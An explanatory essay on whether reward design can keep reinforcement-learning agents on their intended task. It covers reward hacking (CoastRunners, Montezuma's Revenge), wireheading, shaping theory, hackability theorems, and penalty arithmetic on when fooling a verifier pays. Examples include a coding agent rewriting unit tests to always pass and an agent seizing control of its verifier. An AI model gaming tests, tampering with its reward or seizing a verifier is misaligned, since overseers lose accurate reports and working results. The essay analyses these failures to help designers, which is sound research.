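# Can a reward function make the intended task a stable attractor for an AI agent?

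## What would it mean for a task to be a stable attractor?

Reinforcement learning is a way of building software by trial and error. A program (the agent) acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have used it to train systems that play Atari games and Go, to control simulated robots and, more recently, to improve language models that write and run code. Its best-known weakness is that the score is only a proxy for what the designers want, so an agent can sometimes score highly while doing something else. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

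Designers might hope to find a reward function that gives the agent no reason to leave the intended task, and to have training bring the agent back whenever it drifts. The task would then be a stable attractor, a term from dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies how things change over time. The term covers several different claims, and a good argument for one may give no support to another.

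### Agents, policies and rewards

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard picture, in which an agent interacts with an environment in a sequence of steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the pieces on a chessboard or the files on a computer where the agent is working. The agent takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke, and receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A policy usually assigns probabilities to actions, so in a given situation the agent might do one thing 70% of the time and another 30%.

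The designers add a reward function, which attaches a number to each step. The total over an episode (one attempt from start to finish) is the return, and later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 now, 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 after ten steps. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a small recurring reward can add up to more than a single reward of 5. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, meaning the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

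Training starts from an initial policy, which may be random or may imitate human behaviour. Common policy-gradient methods run many attempts, then make the actions in attempts with above-average returns more likely and the actions in attempts with below-average returns less likely. They repeat this cycle, often many thousands of times. The designers' intentions affect these updates only through the reward function. A behaviour that never occurs cannot be reinforced, so training needs exploration, which means trying actions that the policy does not currently prefer. Exploration lets training find both better solutions and flaws in the scoring.

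Leike and colleagues define success as a policy whose behaviour accords with the user's intentions. The environment alone does not determine those intentions. The true reward is what the designers actually want, and the proxy reward is the measurable stand-in they train the agent on.

### The boat that did not race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress round the course. OpenAI had put the game into an internal benchmark on the assumption that the score would reflect racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they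 reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way up the track, it scored about 20% more on average than human players, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

Points from targets that a boat hits while racing are in-bounds reward, because the agent earns them by doing the task as intended. Points from circling in the lagoon are out-of-bounds reward, and the circling is an exploit, a behaviour that earns out-of-bounds reward. Targets add to the score in the same way in both cases, so the two kinds of reward differ only in what the designers intended. The agent never changed the score counter, so this is reward hacking without reward tampering, in which an agent changes the process that computes or delivers its reward.

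*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) traced the trouble to the targets. They work as a shaping reward, a set of small rewards along the way that makes a task easier to learn than a single reward at the end would. Here the small rewards changed which policy was optimal, so a better learning algorithm would only have made the agent circle more efficiently. *Specification gaming* also acknowledges that no objective test separates cheating from ingenuity. At one end of its spectrum is a robot arm that was rewarded for the height of a red block's bottom face and flipped the block over instead of stacking it. At the other is Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. Both were surprising ways to score, but people welcomed only Move 37.

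### A ball in a bowl

A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a gentle push, so the bottom is a stable attractor. A ball balanced on top of an upturned bowl rolls away for good at the slightest push. A ball in a dent high on a hillside settles back into the dent after a gentle push, but a hard push sends it into the valley below.

For an agent in training, the ball's position represents the policy, and lower ground represents higher return. Training moves the policy toward higher return, as gravity pulls the ball downhill. The pushes are whatever disturbs the policy, such as an unlucky batch of attempts, a change in the mix of tasks, or an odd action tried during exploration. In these terms, the CoastRunners boat's policy had settled in a deep valley. If its timing slipped a little, it would hit fewer targets and score less, and training would restore the timing. Circling was the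 stable attractor, and racing was at best a shallow dip higher up the slope.

### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that a reward function makes the intended task stable can mean that no available behaviour scores higher than the intended one. This property, *optimality*, depends on the reward function and the environment, not on how the agent learns. To establish it, designers must compare the intended behaviour with everything else the agent could do, including things nobody has thought of, and a single counterexample disproves it. The boat's lagoon was such a counterexample. The usual response is to edit the reward and train again. For the boat, Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, suggests adding waypoints to the reward function or deleting the targets from the game. Such changes address the flaw somebody noticed. A general guarantee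 is much harder to obtain, since formal work on proxies has found that a reward must meet very demanding conditions before it is safe to optimise.

An agent may also fail to learn the intended task even when the reward function makes it optimal. Suppose the designers had added a bonus for finishing, large enough to make racing the best policy. A boat that already circled the lagoon might never cross the finish line and so never collect the bonus. It would then go on circling, even though racing would be stable once learned.

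A more modest claim is that training which starts near the intended behaviour won't reach a higher-scoring one, even though one exists. This is *metastability*, like a ball that stays in a dent because nothing pushes it over the rim. It depends on where the policy starts, how widely it explores, how large each adjustment is and how long training runs, though none of these affects which behaviour is optimal. OpenAI's first suggested remedy for the boat was of this kind. The company reasoned that an agent that learned from human demonstrations would race, because the vast majority of humans do. If the designers then trained that agent on the game's score, the lagoon would still score more, and they would have to argue that further training would not lead there. A record of good behaviour is decent evidence for this while conditions stay the same, but weak evidence about a longer run or a wider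 search.

The remaining claim, *self-maintenance*, is that the agent stays stable because its own goals lead it to avoid whatever would pull it away. The ball analogy fails here because a ball cannot foresee a slope, while an agent that plans might. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses a highly addictive drug for fear of becoming addicted. He describes the human brain as running a kind of reinforcement learning with a reward function, made up of innate signals, and a value function, a learned estimate of how good a plan is. The drug would produce high reward, but the person's value function gives the plan of taking it a low value. The value function determines the choice because the person consults it before acting, whereas the reward arrives only after taking the drug. Some people even change their reward to match their values, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine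 that makes drinking unpleasant.

This is only partly reassuring for designers, because the same mechanism would protect whatever goals an agent had, good or bad. Byrnes presents the drug case as a problem for the programmer. The eventual aims of an agent that edits its own reward function are hard to predict. Anyone arguing from self-maintenance therefore has to show that the agent acquired the right goals and that it can recognise in advance which actions would endanger them. Nothing in the CoastRunners episode suggests that the boat's controller had such foresight.

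### Instability or optimal policy?

The disagreement is clearest in the extreme case where an agent gains control of its own reward signal. AISafety.info's *what is wireheading* defines wireheading as directly stimulating an agent's reward mechanism instead of achieving the agent's goals in the world. The name comes from experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains.

On the web forum LessWrong, Oleg Trott, a scientist with a background in molecular modelling, wrote that AI trained on rewards from human teachers would wirehead as it became smarter and more powerful. A reader objected that most humans know about wireheading, including drugs, and do not choose it. In *All of Oleg Trott's Comments + Replies*, Trott answered that drugs carry penalties for humans, such as hangovers and ill health, while an AI driven entirely by reinforcement learning would anticipate no downside.

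The commenter RogerDearnaley then treated the problem as a training defect that engineers already manage. The commenter agreed that a not-yet-intelligent agent with unrestricted access to some simple source of reward would very likely wirehead, and said that people therefore do their best not to build systems that way. Most current systems are not trained by reinforcement learning alone, partly because the method "has instabilities like this". A language model first learns to predict text, and the later reinforcement stage penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started.

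Trott rejected the diagnosis, writing that wireheading "is not an instability, local optimum, or overfitting" but the optimal policy whenever some of the agent's actions let it choose the maximum reward. He allowed that a strong enough penalty could prevent it, but only by working against the goal of reinforcement learning. He claimed only that a superintelligent algorithm would find this policy, and he admitted that he had no mathematical proof of that claim.

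His conditional statement is close to true by definition. If some action sets the reward to its maximum and the agent can keep taking it, no other policy can earn more. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) argues similarly that reinforcement learning works badly for generally intelligent agents because it gives them an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor. But an incentive in this sense concerns which policy earns the most reward, while RogerDearnaley was talking about where training goes. They can both be right, because the intended task can be metastable without being optimal.

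They disagree about whether greater capability closes the gap. *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, another forum post, expects sufficiently powerful learning algorithms to tend to choose policies that wirehead. This claim is about the algorithms, not the policies they produce. A reader's reply adds that training will reinforce a policy that short-circuits its reward if and only if that policy occurs at some point. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the related point that the theorems guaranteeing convergence to an optimal policy hold only under certain conditions, and that a learning algorithm that did guarantee this outcome could force its learner to become a drug addict. Humans plainly do not learn that way, but Trott asserted without proof that a very capable artificial agent would.

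The human evidence settles less than either side of the exchange supposed, because observing that people abstain from drugs doesn't show why they do. On Trott's account, abstaining is the optimal policy, and people who abstain have correctly judged the total harm of taking the drug. On Byrnes's account, abstinence is an example of self-maintenance, because the drug would score well but values people learned beforehand stop them from taking it.

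RogerDearnaley's practical reassurance is also less convincing now. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of a textbook on training language models with human feedback, reports that many recipes for training reasoning models on automatically checkable answers now use no KL penalty. Where developers keep the penalty, *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* argues that it stops being a reliable control on an advanced agent if the starting model is a Bayesian predictor of trusted behaviour. The case for metastability therefore cannot rest on the penalty alone, though this does not mean that present models seize their reward signals.

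### A coding agent with two routes

Byrnes mentions a case that needs no electrodes, in which a reward function for writing code gives points for passing unit tests (small programs that check whether other code behaves correctly). If the agent can edit the tests, it can replace them with a line that always reports success.

In a simplified version of this, a coding agent gets one attempt at one task. A program, model or person, called the verifier, judges the attempt, and the agent earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Discounting doesn't matter because the only reward comes at the end. The agent can attempt the task honestly, which succeeds with probability 0.8. Assuming the verifier always judges honest work correctly, the honest route has an expected return of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, all of it in-bounds.

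Alternatively, the agent can try to fool the verifier. This earns the same reward of 1 with probability q, and 0 otherwise. The honest route produces a working program with probability 0.8, a figure chosen arbitrarily to keep the arithmetic simple. Fooling the verifier never produces one, so its true reward is zero whatever q is. The value of q depends on how many weaknesses the verifier has and how good the agent is at finding them, and both can change during training.

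## Can a reward function be written so that the intended behaviour scores best?

In the coding example, honest work scores best as long as q, the chance of fooling the verifier, stays below 0.8. Some designers would be satisfied with a *correct optimum*, meaning that the intended behaviour scores best. Others would also want a *correct ranking*, meaning that whenever one behaviour outscores another, it is at least as good.

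Suppose a coding agent's attempts to fool the verifier succeed with probability q = 0.3. An agent that tries to fool the verifier every time scores 0.3 on average and never produces a working program. An agent that works honestly on a quarter of its attempts and submits nothing on the rest scores 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and produces a working program a fifth of the time. The agent that always cheats therefore gets more reward than the one that sometimes works honestly, although an agent that always works honestly scores 0.8, more than either.

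Researchers have proved that, in principle, a reward function can nearly always be written so that the intended behaviour scores best. They have also proved that a proxy reward can almost never rank behaviours correctly unless it ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

### Rewards that make a chosen behaviour optimal

Leike and colleagues give a short proof for the optimum. A history is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. If H isn't empty, the designers can pay the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H, and any policy that maximises this reward will then behave as intended with probability 1. (Strictly, the agent must also be able to stay inside H whatever the environment does, which bad luck could prevent.)

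That reward depends on everything the agent has ever done. Most reinforcement learning uses a simpler kind, a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes the state that follows. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that a Markov reward is enough when the target is a single policy whose actions depend only on the current state. The reward is 0 for any action the target policy might take in that state and −1 for every other action. The target policy scores 0, and no policy can score higher. If the target policy always takes the same action in a given state, any policy that ever behaves differently scores less than 0.

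In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three types of task that specify more than a single best policy: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies from better to worse, and a partial ordering of trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. An ordering of trajectories can express a task such as reaching a goal safely in under thirty steps. For each type, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture. In one example, an agent moves on a grid, its state is just its position, and its task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

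A smaller case shows how this can happen. An agent passes back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and the task is to press red in one room and blue in the other, either way round. For both solutions to be optimal, red and blue must be equally good in each room. But then pressing red in both rooms is also optimal, even though it fails the task. No choice of reward values avoids this if the reward ignores which button the agent pressed last.

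I think this matters little in most cases to someone who only wants the agent to stay on task, because a designer who would be happy with either solution can pick one, such as red then blue, and make it the optimum.

The impossibility results matter more when designers want to leave the agent a free choice among several good solutions. Even then, designers can often get around them by adding the last button pressed to the state, so that the reward can depend on it, or by no longer requiring acceptable policies to score equally. Suppose the only unacceptable policy is pressing blue in both rooms. No reward function makes the other three policies score equally and this one score lower, but giving slightly less reward for blue than for red in each room makes it score lowest, which is all the designers need.

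Abel and colleagues also measured how common the problem is. For each condition, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every condition, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

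More encouragingly, the paper also shows that for any finite environment, an algorithm can find a suitable reward, or establish that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm computes how often each one visits each state. It does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action, then solves a system of linear inequalities to find a reward under which the acceptable policies score highest.

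### Hints that leave the optimum alone

Designers usually start from a goal rather than a list of acceptable policies. They reward reaching the goal and add shaping rewards along the way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent steering a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its goal. The agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely without arriving.

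The arithmetic behind this kind of failure is simple. Suppose an agent starts two steps from a goal that pays 10, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the designers add a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away. Walking straight there earns 1 on the first step and 1 + 10 on the second, so the return is 1 + 0.99 × 11 ≈ 11.9. Stepping forward, then back, then forward again for ever earns

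1 + 0 + 0.99² + 0 + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3.

The best policy is to pace up and down in front of the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designers first choose a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, such as minus its distance from the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

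F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state with higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over a whole path, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later pairs cancel in the same way, so the sum telescopes to −Φ(s₀) plus a final term. That term vanishes if the path goes on for ever, because discounting shrinks it to zero, or if the path ends in a state with potential zero. Every path from the same starting state therefore collects the same total bonus. Adding the same amount to every policy's return can't change how the policies rank, including which is best.

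In the example, Φ is −2 at the start, −1 one step from the goal and 0 at the goal. The first step forward now earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01, the step into the goal earns 1, and a step back from the middle earns −0.98. The agent that finishes earns 1.01 + 0.99 × 1 = 2 in bonuses. The agent that paces earns 1.01 − 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.04 on each round trip, and with discounting these bonuses also add up to 2 over an infinite future.

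| Reward | Finishing | Pacing for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 9.9 | 0 |
| Goal, plus 1 per step towards it | 11.9 | 50.3 |
| Goal, plus the potential-based bonus | 11.9 | 2.0 |

The two bonuses give the finisher the same 11.9, so a designer who watched only successful runs would see almost no difference between them.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also proves that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designers assume more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

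The guarantee has two limits. If a time limit can cut an episode short in a state with nonzero potential, the final term no longer vanishes, and the total bonus depends on the agent's state at that point. More importantly, potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's optimum, whether good or bad. No potential function would stop the coding agent from preferring to fool the verifier once q exceeds 0.8. A potential function alone could not have fixed the boat race either, because the optimum under the game's own score was already wrong.

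### When a proxy misranks policies

Skalse and colleagues made the demand for a correct ranking precise. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected return under two reward functions, such as the true reward and a proxy. The pair of reward functions is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Changes that leave either reward the same don't count, so an unhackable proxy may miss an improvement but never rises when the true reward falls.

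Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each combination is a policy, so there are eight, and a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms the robot cleans.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Misranked pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone beats bedroom and kitchen by 1 to 0 on the proxy, but loses by 1 to 2 in truth |
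| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom beat kitchen alone by 2 to 1 on the proxy, but lose by 2.5 to 3 in truth |

A proxy can leave out one room without harm, but not two. It can also ignore differences in value between rooms until the kitchen becomes worth more than the other two together. Roughly, a proxy can omit details that together matter no more than any single detail it keeps. The paper found no simple rule beyond checking every pair of room choices.

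Even the harmless cases are harmless only if the robot never acts at random. In the first row of the table, for example, the proxy ignores the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen scores 2 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans the bedroom and kitchen, and cleans the attic 99% of the time, scores 1.99 on the proxy and 2.99 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the second robot lower, even though its true reward is 0.99 higher.

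This is an instance of the paper's main theorem, which holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions. When the agent may choose among all policies, including random ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score.

### Why the theorem holds

A policy's *visit count* for a state and action is how often it takes that action in that state, with later occasions given less weight through the discount factor. The proof starts from the fact that a policy's expected return is the sum of each visit count times the corresponding reward. In the pacing example, the agent that finishes steps forward once from the start (a count of 1) and once from the middle (a count of 0.99). With rewards of 1 and 11, it earns 1 × 1 + 0.99 × 11 ≈ 11.9. The pacing agent steps forward from the start about 50.3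 times in discounted terms and back from the middle about 49.7 times. These steps have rewards of 1 and 0, so it earns 50.3 × 1 + 49.7 × 0 = 50.3.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. A reward function is then a direction in this space, and a policy's return measures how far it lies in that direction. Policies with equal returns lie on a flat sheet at right angles to the direction, like points on a contour line on a map. If two reward functions point in different directions, their sheets cross at an angle, leaving a wedge between them. Moving from the crossing into this wedge raises one return and lowers the other.

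If a policy has room to move in every direction, some small change will take it into that wedge, and the policies before and after the change are a misranked pair. In the robot example, the change was to clean the attic 1% less often and the kitchen always. The wedge disappears only if the sheets coincide, in which case the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders. Because returns are linear in the visit counts, rewards that rank policies identically in one small region rank them identically everywhere. A potential-based bonus is consistent with this because it adds the same total to every policy, leaving the rankings unchanged.

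The theorem still holds if we ignore how a proxy ranks incompetent policies and compare only good ones. Skalse and colleagues proved the same impossibility among policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, however narrow, and among policies that are nearly deterministic, because policies in both sets can still vary in every direction. For example, the two cleaning robots score 2 and 1.99 on a proxy whose maximum is 2.

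### Finite lists of policies

The wedge argument relies on moving to neighbouring policies, which a finite list doesn't have. Skalse and colleagues proved the opposite result for finite lists: for any true reward, there is a proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, yet never reverses the order of two policies on the list. The proof gradually rotates the true reward until it points in the opposite direction. At some point a pair of policies must swap places, and they tie just before they swap. The reward function at the first tie is a suitable proxy, because it no longer distinguishes that pair but has not reversed any other. The rotation must avoid reward functions on which every policy ties, but there is normally enough room to go round them.

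*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in this statement. The original theorem required only that at least two policies on the list have different visit counts, but the proof also needs the visit counts not to all lie on one straight line. A list of two policies shows why, because two points always lie on a line. A proxy can only rank the pair as the true reward does (equivalent), reverse them (hackable) or tie them (constant). The paper treats the gap as a minor oversight that is easy to fix, and the correction doesn't affect the main theorem.

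The finite case applies to a company choosing which of ten finished models to release by their test scores, but not to an agent in mid-training, because small adjustments to its action probabilities can take it in any direction. The more varied the policies on a finite list, the sooner the first tie is likely to occur in the rotation, and the less the resulting proxy can differ from the true reward. Reward functions also can't always produce every ordering of a finite list. In a world with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of the four deterministic policies correspond to any reward function.

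### A correct reward with an incorrect world model

The same trouble can arise even when the reward is perfect. Some agents learn a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and then plan or train inside it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that, on any set of policies that can be varied slightly in every direction, every pair of world models is exploitable unless both rank all policies the same way or one gives every policy the same score.

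The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because returns are linear in rewards but not in the probabilities of moving between states. The new proof relies on a policy's return being a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, which makes it smooth enough to compare its slopes under two world models. If some small change of policy raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, the models rank two policies in opposite orders. If no policy has such a change, the models agree on the whole ranking. The paper recovers the theorem about rewards as a special case. It has no general guarantee for finite lists of policies, although its counterexample is a benign task in which every possible world model ranks the three listed policies in the same order.

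Small errors of prediction produce bounded mistakes, however, and the paper works out how large they can get. It calls two models ε-exploitable if each puts a different policy ahead by more than ε. Let δ be the largest share of probability that one model misplaces, relative to the other, for any state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1, no disagreement larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that matter, is at most

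H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For a tolerance of ε = 1 and a model error of δ = 0.01, the planning horizon H is 11 steps. Cutting the error to 0.0001 extends H to 101 steps, so planning ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times more accurate.

### How much a misranked pair matters

A hackable proxy can still have the right optimum. In the last row of the cleaning table, the proxy gives 1 for every room, which is the wrong value for the kitchen. The highest-scoring policy is still to clean all three rooms, which is also best under the true reward. In the first row, by contrast, no pair of the eight definite policies is misranked, but a robot that skips the kitchen ties for the highest proxy score while getting a true reward of only 2 out of a possible 3. A constant reward is unhackable with respect to any true reward, but gives an agent no reason to clean. So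 a designer who wants the intended behaviour to score best doesn't need an unhackable reward, and having one wouldn't be enough to make them safe.

The size of the misranking also matters, and the strict definition ignores it. If every policy's proxy return is within B of its true return, the policy that scores best on the proxy falls short of the true optimum by at most 2B, because the proxy return can be B too high for that policy and B too low for the truly best one. For example, if the proxy reward is never wrong by more than 0.01 on any step and γ is 0.99, B is at most 1 and the shortfall is at most 2. The difficulty is that the bound must hold for every policy. The CoastRunners score was presumably a fair guide to racing among people who were trying to race, but not for the boat in the lagoon.

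The theorem also doesn't establish which policies training will reach. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path training takes, because the optimisation of large neural networks is poorly understood. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts some pairs of reward functions as hackable when nobody should worry about them. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue it. Hackability, they write, is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who hand-built proxies for several environments and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

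The paper's more sweeping conclusions need the same caution. It concludes that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to broad human values, so designers must either encode those values or risk hacking. The theorem does imply that the two rewards will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, but not that the best way to do the narrow task violates the broad values. For some tasks it won't, and for others, such as maximising the time people spend on a website, it may well. The theorem doesn't distinguish these cases, so designers have to examine the best-scoring behaviour itself. The paper does advise against drawing strong conclusions, and suggests using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking that policy before deployment.

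### From a reward that exists to one that designers can write

The proofs that a correct optimum is possible all assume that the intended behaviour has already been specified in some form. Leike and colleagues' reward requires a test for whether any history is aligned. The reward that gives −1 for every departure from a target policy requires that policy. Abel and colleagues' algorithm needs a complete description of the environment and a list of acceptable policies. In their demonstration, a learner on a small grid with a goal and a fire quickly matched one of two very cautious acceptable policies, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire left it slightly off. They note that the speed was expected, given how much knowledge the list contained. Designers who could supply that much knowledge about a hard task would have little need for reinforcement learning, which is most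 useful when they can recognise success without knowing how to achieve it.

Leike and colleagues list practical obstacles to applying their proof that a suitable reward function exists. A learned reward model must be able to represent the right function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data, and generalise correctly to new situations. Abel and colleagues add that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who is unsure where the agent will operate may therefore have no correct reward to write.

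Marklund and colleagues point out that designers are especially likely to make the mistake of rewarding the means as well as the end. Their simplest environment has three states. In the common state, the agent earns 0 and has a small chance at each step of moving on to an instrumental goal, where it loses 1. It then reaches the true goal, where it earns a large prize before returning to the common state. If the prize is 100 and the chance of moving on is 1%, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward function instead gives 5 for the instrumental goal because it lies on the way to the prize. Under this proxy, staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step, while completing cycles earns only 105/102 ≈ 1.03. The best-scoring agent therefore stays there forever and loses 1 per step in true reward, the worst result possible.

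Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment, mixing means and ends to any fixed degree, however slight, has the same effect once the prize is large enough and the chance of moving on is small enough. A credit of 5 is slight beside a prize of 100, but it is about five times what the agent can honestly earn per step, so the result is consistent with the bound of 2B. The proof covers only this environment, but two of the environment's features seem common: states with high reward that the agent can't revisit often, and stepping stones that it can revisit as often as it likes. A boat race has both. If the designers had used the same information as a potential, the agent would have earned a bonus for reaching the stepping stone and nothing more for staying there.

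Learning the reward from people instead of writing it by hand can lead to the same mistake. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm fits a reward to their choices. The algorithm assumes that they judged only what happened within each clip, but people also consider where a clip is leading. Marklund and colleagues show that if they do, and the clips are single steps from the same state, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state plus a constant. The stepping stone is then rewarded as an end in itself. In the three-state environment, with the same 1% chance of moving on, this leads to the worst policy once the prize is worth slightly more than 1.

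They cite an agent playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which it has to use a ladder to fetch a key. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that is rewarded for intermediate steps of exposure therapy, such as a patient resisting a compulsion for one minute. Since a cured patient stops coming, the therapist would score best by always asking for one minute and never building up to longer periods. They acknowledge that the provider would presumably notice and fix this, but the repaired reward might contain another intermediate step that the therapist could repeat.

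## Can caps, penalties or short horizons make leaving the task not worthwhile?

Designers who can't write a flawless reward might still make its flaws not worth exploiting. Cheating is usually risky, because the attempt may fail or someone may notice it. An agent that maximises expected reward compares what it expects to earn by cheating with what it expects to earn by doing the task. Designers can influence this comparison by capping the reward an exploit can earn, penalising the attempts they catch, or training the agent on near-term reward alone. Some researchers would instead make the agent averse to risk.

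### The arithmetic of cheating

In the coding example, honest work earns 0.8 on average, while fooling the verifier earns 1 with probability q. Suppose a failed attempt to fool it now costs c, because the verifier notices and deducts points. Cheating then has an expected return of q − (1 − q)c, which beats honest work when

q > (0.8 + c)/(1 + c).

A penalty of 1 raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 0.98. For a penalty of c, the threshold is 1 − 0.2/(1 + c), so moving it closer to 1 takes ever larger penalties.

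These figures assume that a successful exploit earns no more than honest success. If it could earn 100, then even with a penalty of 9, attempting it would be worthwhile whenever 100q − 9(1 − q) exceeds 0.8, or q is above about 0.09. Raising the threshold back to 0.98 would take a penalty of 4,860. Capping the reward at 1 also restores that threshold, with the penalty still at 9, because an exploit can then earn no more than honest success. If honest work is also certain to succeed, an exploit can at most match its expected reward.

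The coding agent's original binary reward, 1 or 0, is the simplest kind of cap. Without penalties, the agent only has to compare its chance of getting the 1 by doing the task with its chance of getting it some other way. A cap in the scoring code works only if the agent can't rewrite that code. If it can, the cap has to be in how the agent values rewards, so that it values a reward of a million no more than a reward of 1.

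The same formula works for any chance of honest success. The table gives the value of q above which cheating pays.

| Chance that honest work succeeds | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 | Penalty of 9, exploit pays 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |

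An agent can end up in the top row partway through a task. If it has seen its honest program fail and has no time left to fix it, it expects no further reward from honest work. With a capped reward and no penalty, any chance of fooling the verifier then makes cheating worthwhile. A cap therefore protects easy tasks much better than hard ones. But training needs tasks that the agent sometimes fails, because there is nothing to reinforce if every attempt scores the same.

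### Paying for certainty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a more general objection to limited goals in *Superintelligence* (2014). As the reading-group post *Superintelligence 12* summarises it, an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips would never have a reason to stop. Once it had apparently made them, it could always gain a little by becoming more certain that there were ten, and it might turn ever more of the world into equipment for checking. A capped reward has the same weakness. If honest work succeeds 99.9% of the time and seizing control of the verifier would succeed 99.99% of the time, a strict maximiser has no reason to forgo seizing control, even though the average gain is only 0.0009 of the maximum reward.

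The objection holds only if the drastic plan is less likely to fail than the modest one. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent miscounted its paperclips, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that people would stop it and withhold its reward if it seized a factory to recount them. Seizing the factory would then lower its expected reward by about 0.001. For an agent without a cap, if seizing the factory could multiply its reward by 100, a chance of success just over 1% would make it worthwhile.

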